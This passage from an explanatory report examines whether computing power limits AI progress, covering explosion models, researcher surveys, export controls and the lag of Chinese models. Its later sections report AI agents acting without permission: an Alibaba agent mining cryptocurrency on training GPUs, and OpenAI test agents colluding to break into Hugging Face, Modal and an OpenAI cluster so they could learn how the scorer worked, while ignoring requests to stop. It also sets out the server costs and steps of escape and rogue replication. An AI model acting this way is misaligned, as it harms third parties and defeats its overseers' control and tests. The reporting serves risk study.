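Factors other than chips could also hold back 20 million researchers. Trammell points out that some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer do more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. Researchers also have to divide up the work and combine their results.

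Trammell calls the tools for organising researchers, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents, "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the capacity to organise them, whichever is scarcer. If this capacity grows at least as fast as the workforce, the usual results hold. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it keep accelerating.

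Cunningham and colleagues report an early measurement by METR, where two of them work. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence that giving today's agents more inference compute soon stops helping.

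Ord focuses on what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to go from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which computers would be infinitely fast. In the 17-month calculation, software quality would likewise become infinite after about 19 months if the doublings kept getting shorter.

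Hardly anyone believes that capability would literally become infinite by a fixed date, but Ord shows what this would require in theory. The generation time, which is how long each trip round the loop takes, would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large each improvement is.

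Ord thinks the generation time likely has a minimum. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model between large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer can finish a run sooner only by making it smaller or more efficient, so a shortage of compute can also lengthen the generation time.

Suppose each cycle of the feedback loop doubles software quality and takes at least a month. With the numbers from the 17-month calculation, the first six doublings would take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and every later one would take a month. The pace of progress would level off at 4.5 times today's and never reach ten times. But software that doubles in quality every month improves about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with about 6-fold at the starting pace. A minimum cycle time would therefore keep growth from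 becoming infinite in a finite time, but it would not make such rapid progress much easier to control.

According to Ord, progress during an intelligence explosion could speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off as it approached some limit. That limit might be far below the most intelligent system physics allows, for instance because a particular kind of chip or neural network had reached its best possible performance.

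He adds that most of these models describe an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence. They predict how many researchers of roughly human ability a developer could run. A real explosion could be faster, because the researchers would also be getting smarter. It could also be narrower, because AI learns best where a computer can check the answers, and even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that is good at politics or at planning a long campaign. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that rapid progress in easily checked skills, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than rapid progress in all skills.

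### Whether the loop already sustains itself

All these models start after AI has taken over AI research completely. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to make progress accelerate without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

- The return to research: how fast algorithms improve, divided by how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they use a value of 1.
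- The effect of capability on research: how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point more capable on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This is the unknown.
- The effect of algorithms on capability: how much the index rises when algorithms become more efficient. They use a value of 6.5.

The unknown must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain.

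- Gain per index point: 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9%
- Total gain needed over 16 points at 15% each: 1.15^16 = about ninefold

On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful for research, so the latest models may be worth more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

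The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows the threshold for some of these estimates, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly saving from better algorithms | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 23% |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
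| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the 6-fold estimate is right, developers may already be close to the threshold, and at 10-fold they would have passed it. But the higher rates come from more recent years, when research effort was probably also growing faster, which would raise the threshold.

A second method in the same paper gives a less dramatic result. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At the top of the range, developers would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI to reach 15%, and at the bottom even the entire budget would not be enough. With a fixed stock of chips, much of the compute for running AI would have to be taken from experiments.

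The tasks that AI cannot do could also stop the loop. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that three things determine how much AI speeds up any field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short spurt of progress. If training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

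In practice, the stock of chips would not stay fixed, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this economic loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop could not. In that case, access to new chips would determine whether progress ran away, consistent with the speed claim.

### What the laboratories could measure

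A few companies hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure the elasticity of substitution directly, in which a laboratory gives its research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compares their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but cheaper if the laboratory varied the amount of AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

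To find out whether experiments have to grow with frontier runs, outsiders would need to know how much compute each company spent each year on experiments and on final training. These figures would replace the constant ratio of one third in Whitfill and Wu's data. Companies could also report how often ideas that worked in small models failed in large ones, and whether AI is getting better at predicting these failures. If small tests stay reliable as models grow, the estimate of 2.58 becomes much more believable.

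Other measurements would narrow down the speed. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving at several sizes of training run, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on how much they spend running AI researchers. Ord suggests that governments require frontier developers to report their generation times. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see how many agents can work on it before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

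Chan and colleagues think governments should consider making companies report much of this, because a developer could automate its research without anyone outside noticing. Such reports would give a better estimate of whether progress is accelerating now, but could not prove whether it will later explode or fade. Ord points out that the outcome depends on returns at levels of capability no one has reached.

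## Evidence from surveys and from laboratories short of chips

Until companies publish such figures, outsiders can ask AI researchers what limits them and watch how laboratories manage with too few chips. In a 2022 survey, most researchers ranked talent ahead of compute. Chinese laboratories, which the United States has tried to keep from buying the best chips, trail American ones by months. This weakens the case for compute less than it appears to.

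### What researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. The survey ran mostly in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET used conference papers, journals and LinkedIn to list about 31,000 AI researchers and engineers in the United States. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together under 2% of the list. Of those who finished the survey, two-thirds worked at universities and 29% in industry.

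| Question | Talent or more researchers | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Strongly agree it drove AI progress over the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agree it will drive progress over the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

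Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never turned down a project because of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. When asked about the whole field's past progress, they ranked compute as the most important factor. Their answers about their own work and about the field can both be right if most research needs few chips but the best-known advances needed many. They expected better algorithms to matter most over the next decade.

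Academics had spent less on compute than people in industry but reported using chips for about as many hours. The comparison counts an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, so academics may still have had less computing power. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had outgrown their access, but they were about as worried about the next decade as industry staff were. CSET also reports that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

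The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, but even they used far less than a frontier training run does. The survey's top category for a person's most compute-intensive project began at 500,000 chip-hours, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the category below. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example of a training run uses 500,000 chip-hours in five hours.

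Researchers also choose projects that suit the compute they have. One respondent reported deliberately picking work that a lack of compute would not block, and having several lifetimes' worth of such work. That person would truthfully report no shortage, even if more chips would have led to quite different research. The survey is good evidence that an ordinary AI project depends more on skill than on chips, but it provides little evidence about what limits the few projects that might produce a dangerous model.

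A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked respondents directly how much of the field's progress over the past decade would have been lost if various inputs had grown half as much. They estimated the largest loss from slower falls in the price of compute, and the smallest from less effort by researchers or slower progress in algorithms. The paper treats the small differences between these estimates as evidence against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. However, many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question.

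### Whether the answer has changed

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. Eleven interviews mentioned compute as a possible limit on AI that does AI research, and five mentioned data.

Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release such an AI. In ten interviews, people said that a company short of chips would have to choose between serving customers and doing its own research. One former frontier researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

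Respondents still mentioned talent. Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas and carrying out experiments, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Some thought the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which experienced scientists also struggle to do. If they are right, a company with plenty of chips and AI researchers could still waste both on poor experiments.

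The two studies don't establish that compute has overtaken talent since 2022, because they asked different people different questions. CSET asked about respondents' own projects, while Field and colleagues asked about a future in which AI does the research. Field and colleagues also didn't use a random sample. They invited 182 people and recruited some of their 25 participants through personal contacts. The CSET respondents who used the most compute were already worried about it in 2022, so the apparent change may mostly reflect who was answering. Repeating the CSET survey inside frontier companies would be much more informative.

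### What the companies spend

Budgets are better evidence about the frontier than opinions, although most of the figures are second-hand. IAPS cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. The compute spending presumably includes the chips that serve customers, whereas the earlier estimate that researchers' salaries make up a third of costs covers only model development.

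Heavy spending on chips does not show that researchers matter less, since a good researcher makes a large cluster more valuable and companies compete hard for both. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. It is also hard to tell from budgets whether one input can replace the other, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two readings of much the same spending data.

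The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the most solid of the earlier figures on how companies divide their compute, because both companies had to disclose their research spending to investors, although outsiders estimated the cost of the final training runs. OpenAI's figures, including the roughly even split between research and customers in 2025, are harder to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute used for their initial training runs. Disclosure would show rivals how much hardware a company has and how productively it uses it. Companies also classify their work differently, so even honest disclosures might not be comparable.

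MiniMax and Z.ai are short of chips by American standards, yet they put more than three-quarters of their research compute into experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. They would have little reason to do that if they could learn what they needed from other companies' publications.

### DeepSeek and the export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the others mostly unchanged. If compute is decisive, the restrictions should have set Chinese laboratories back.

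Chinese laboratories have less computing power than American ones. IAPS puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

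DeepSeek persuaded many people that none of this mattered. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, for 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The number is believable, because that many hours at a third of peak speed gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the earlier estimate from the model's size and training data.

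But the $5.6 million covers only the final run, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs took 12% to 23% of research compute spending at DeepSeek, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would be $25 million to $45 million, before salaries. That is still cheap, but DeepSeek was matching a model that OpenAI had released in early 2023, with better chips and nearly two more years of published research to draw on.

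DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said more recently that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Both men would benefit from looser export controls or more government support, but their companies' spending on experiments suggests that they believed what they said.

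### How far behind they are

Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. This makes them easy for outsiders to test. The table uses scores and compute estimates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (SpaceXAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
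| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | No estimate | 154 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute, and nearly as well as GPT-5 with an eleventh. The compute figures for the two American models are speculative and each score has a margin of error of several points, but a ninetyfold difference is too large for these uncertainties to explain. The result is hard to reconcile with the capability claim that the choice of method matters little compared with scale. However, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were no longer the best American models by the time Kimi K2.5 came out.

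Government testers have measured the same lag in hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

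| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, Epoch AI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, early 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 on cyber tasks, AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models of 2026 on cyber tasks, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 overall, CAISI | About 6 months |

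The lag of open-weight models is not clearly growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the gap AISI measured in cyber skills narrowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used a different method and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

### How large a lag to expect

A tenth of the compute sounds as if it should put a laboratory years behind. It would not, because the leaders' effective compute grows so quickly. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods. It will reach each level of capability after a delay equal to the time in which effective compute grows tenfold. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms save another threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year:

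- Delay: log(10) ÷ log(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

| Yearly saving from better algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 7 months |

Chinese models lag by seven months on average, which is at the bottom of this range and therefore consistent with the view that compute is the main thing separating the leading companies from the rest. The four-month lag of open-weight models is shorter than the calculation predicts, and would fit a threefold shortage of compute better than a tenfold one. The calculation is rough, and training compute for the best models has recently grown more slowly than fivefold a year, which would lengthen the expected lag and leave more of the catching up unexplained.

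The natural experiment also lacks a good control group. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 came more than a year later. It was Llama 3.1-405B, from Meta, which could buy as many chips as it could afford. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. European companies can buy American chips too, and none has produced a model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023. But Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that all of Europe's major known AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the one at New Carlisle. Export controls are only one of the factors that affect who keeps up, along with money, staff and the willingness to build.

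### Chips and knowledge that get through

The controls have not cut Chinese laboratories off completely. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips before the controls began, and H800s were legal to buy until late 2023. Epoch AI says that Chinese companies have also smuggled chips and rented them through the cloud. Nobody knows exactly how much compute they gained this way, so any estimate of how a given shortage affects a laboratory is uncertain. Epoch AI also warns in its work on training compute in China that its coverage of Chinese models may be less complete.

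Knowledge spreads more easily than chips. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because imitators still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders can copy them in return.

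Distillation probably helps the followers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. About 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. The results depend on the subject:

| Model | Parameters used per token | School competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
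|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model nearly matched its teacher's score in mathematics but scored a third lower in science. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so the small model did only slightly better than guessing. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces a tenfold shortage of compute severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. That reduction is roughly what would be needed to explain the four-month lag. It would also mean that part of the Chinese laboratories' success depends on compute that American companies had already used. The Chinese laboratories would lose this help if those companies kept their best models to themselves.

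After DeepSeek-R1 came out, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that the chip shortage had forced Chinese laboratories to find efficient methods, and that they would be formidable once China could make its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and universities would be producing most of the new algorithms. This is a good answer to the claim that chips are a handicap, but Villasenor was worried about a country that learns to be efficient and later gets the chips. Epoch AI has a better reply, which is that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute to test ideas with.

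### What the lag in months leaves out

Public benchmarks may make trailing laboratories look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers cannot train for. But the private tests could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may not run them well.

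A lag in months also measures the age of the closed model a follower can match, rather than the follower's distance from today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index. It matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

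The difference can be even larger on the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. Distillation is one possible explanation, since a model that learns from another's answers may pick up common skills better than rare ones.

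The means claim depends on how many copies of a model its developer can run, which benchmark scores don't measure. Horinger, at seven per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, has about 105,000 H100-equivalents. At the earlier estimate of 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, Horinger could run 1.6 million workers and Colossus 2 about 22 million. A Chinese laboratory could match an American model's scores within months and still have an AI workforce less than a tenth the size. Cheaper models might make up some of the difference. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

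The developer's chips don't limit how many copies of an open-weight model can run, though. Anyone can download the model and run it in an American data centre, and can usually remove its safeguards. Some harmful uses also need very few copies. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

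## What AI agents have done with computing power they were not given

The means claim covers AI that takes hardware nobody gave it, as well as AI used as a tool, such as a model that attacks a browser because somebody asked it to. Until recently the evidence for AI taking hardware was all theoretical, but there are now a few real cases. AI agents have diverted their developers' chips and broken into other companies' servers without instructions to do either. In neither of the two main cases did an AI take over chips to run more copies of itself, and in the larger one the agents were trying to pass a test.

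### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an Alibaba agent that writes software and uses tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs, and their times matched episodes when ROME was running code. In one case the agent had opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. It had also diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency.

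Nobody had asked ROME to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests a means to an end, but the paper does not identify an end that the money would have served. An agent in this kind of training tries many actions, and mining may have been just one of them. The paper does not report that the mining earned ROME a higher reward or that ROME tried to spend the proceeds, and evidence of either would make the case for a drive to acquire resources much stronger. It also does not say how much GPU time the mining used.

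### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is far better documented. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running with reduced safeguards.

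According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are server processes that handle datasets. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a container (a walled-off virtual computer) belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

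This seizure of computing power was small. Even if each of the 41 workers had run on its own eight-chip AI server, the total would have been 328 chips, or about 0.02% of Colossus 2. The true figure was probably much lower, because handling datasets rarely needs AI chips. The models kept running on OpenAI's hardware, and the code on Hugging Face's servers only carried out their instructions. Early on July 12, many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

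The agents probably diverted more compute from OpenAI than from anyone else. Each had a budget for its own test, and their message board let them "pool the computational resources of otherwise separate runs", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin the recruits' own chances. At the earlier estimate of 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, 700 agents would need fewer than 50 chips. These agents reasoned at unusual length, so they probably used more, but still a tiny part of what OpenAI owns.

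### What the agents were trying to do

Many ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also believed that an automated scorer would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking up solutions, which it calls "a primary driver". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On all three accounts, the agents used other people's computers to get information that would help them pass the test.

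The incident supports part of Omohundro's argument about resources. The agents had a narrow goal and no interest in Hugging Face itself, yet they collected credentials and access because these are useful for many purposes. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for anything that might help the group. The agents did not try to take chips, perhaps because their task was impossible with any amount of computing power. Agents told to train the best possible model would have more reason to take chips, but the incident provides no evidence of what they would do.

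Some agents also resembled Bostrom's AI that makes ten paperclips and then keeps checking that it has made ten. Many agents already had the correct answer, but some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they were not sure the scorer would accept it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores.

It is uncertain how typical this behaviour is. OpenAI reports that agents can be more than a hundred times less prone to compromise infrastructure on this test when they run with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. But METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, at least briefly.

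That is a high rate of cooperation, and Karnofsky's argument about defeat by numbers depends on AIs cooperating. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating came from training agents to work together, so agents without such training might cooperate less.

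METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

| What the agents used | Owner | Amount | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for training ROME | ROME's developers | Not published | Unknown, though mining turns computing into money |
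| Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | 41 production workers | Information that would help pass the test |
| A container on Modal | A Modal customer | One container | Test solutions, then a base for the attack |
| Budgets of other test runs | OpenAI | Shares of about 1,200 agents' budgets | Passing the test |
| A research cluster | OpenAI | Administrator access to one cluster | Solving the evaluation, according to OpenAI |

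### The skills needed to escape

To survive outside its developer's control, an AI would have to copy its parameters onto other hardware and keep running there. RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, measures the separate skills this would take, including obtaining the model's parameters, installing a copy on a new machine, and acquiring money or computing power. Success rates on simplified tests of this kind rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

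AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvement has appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". One reason was that they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence at the time that models were trying to replicate spontaneously.

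A 60% success rate on separate tests implies a lower chance of escape, because an agent would have to complete several steps in a row. A model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time, and real systems have defences that simplified tests leave out. But a developer may run thousands of agents at once, so even a small chance of escape for each could add up, especially if the agents shared discoveries as they did on the message board.

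Failed attempts also give people a chance to notice what an agent is doing. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run.

AISI's caution is based on models from 2025 and now looks partly out of date. A year later, OpenAI's agents got into real companies' systems and stayed in Hugging Face's for about two days, until the company cut them off. They did not try to install themselves there, which would have been much harder because frontier models are so large.

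### What one copy needs

Developers rarely publish how large their best models are. Suppose an escaped model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte:

- Memory for the parameters: 10^12 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte
- Memory in a server with eight H100s: 8 × 80 gigabytes = 640 gigabytes, which is too little
- Memory in a server with eight H200s, a later version of the chip: 8 × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough

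Each running copy therefore needs roughly one eight-chip server. At half a byte per parameter, which reduces accuracy somewhat, the model would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on the older server too. The largest file that OpenAI's report describes the agents taking from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes. A terabyte is about 1,400 times as large, though a one-gigabit-per-second connection could move it in a little over two hours.

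One copy of the parameters can serve many agents at once. At 15 workers per chip, an eight-chip server could run about 120. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, the server would rent for $16 an hour, or around $140,000 a year, though newer chips may cost more. A small group of escaped agents would thus need about one engineer's salary a year and a machine that draws some eight kilowatts. An escaped population in the millions would need thousands of these servers.

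### From rogue replication to rogue deployment

METR (2024) examined whether escaped agents could pay for that many in an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents escape, earn money and spend it on hardware for more copies. METR had expected agents to struggle to raise money and to get GPUs without a legal identity. It came to think that neither was a decisive barrier, and that rogue agents could multiply to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. In one of its examples, agents that captured 5% of the existing market in email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

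The cost of a server gives a rough idea of what that money would buy. If the agents earned $200 million a year and spent all of it on chips:

- Servers: $200 million ÷ $140,000 = about 1,400
- Chips: 1,400 × 8 = about 11,000
- AI workers: 1,400 × 120 = about 170,000

This falls within METR's range, but it is less than 0.1% of the AI chips that designers had shipped by late 2025. It also depends on criminals being able to keep renting servers after stealing so much. Police and cloud companies would have strong reasons to find them, and the agents would need better chips every year to keep up with legitimate developers. A rogue population of this size could do serious damage through fraud and hacking, but it would be far too small to overpower humanity by numbers, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

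In August 2025 METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication. *Resource acquisition*, a web page on AI governance that cites this finding, explains that rogue replication requires a model to have goals its developers did not intend, escape, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Better open-weight models have since made one of those conditions easier to meet, because an agent built on one can skip the escape.

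80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's May 2026 work on rogue deployments, in which agents run on an AI company's own hardware without permission. The suggested reason agents would do this is that developers reward them for appearing to solve hard problems by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power often helps. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

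Agents in a rogue deployment run on the company's own computers, so they don't need to steal money, rent servers or secretly copy a terabyte of data out over the network. If agents diverted 1% of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, they would have about 17,000, more than the fraud in METR's example would pay for. ROME's mining and the pooled budgets at OpenAI were both small diversions of this kind. However, the company can switch off its machines as soon as it notices the diversion.

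Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems would get around this by continuing to operate outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. A company can be slow to notice even when the machines are its own. OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in.

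## Proposals to prevent catastrophe by limiting compute

If OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, a government watching from outside would have even less information. Some people who fear a catastrophe therefore want to control the chips that AI systems need. Their proposals range from shutting down every large cluster in the world to making companies publish how they divide their compute. These proposals depend on the lever claim, that compute is the best input to restrict, which can be true even if compute is not the main cause of capability.

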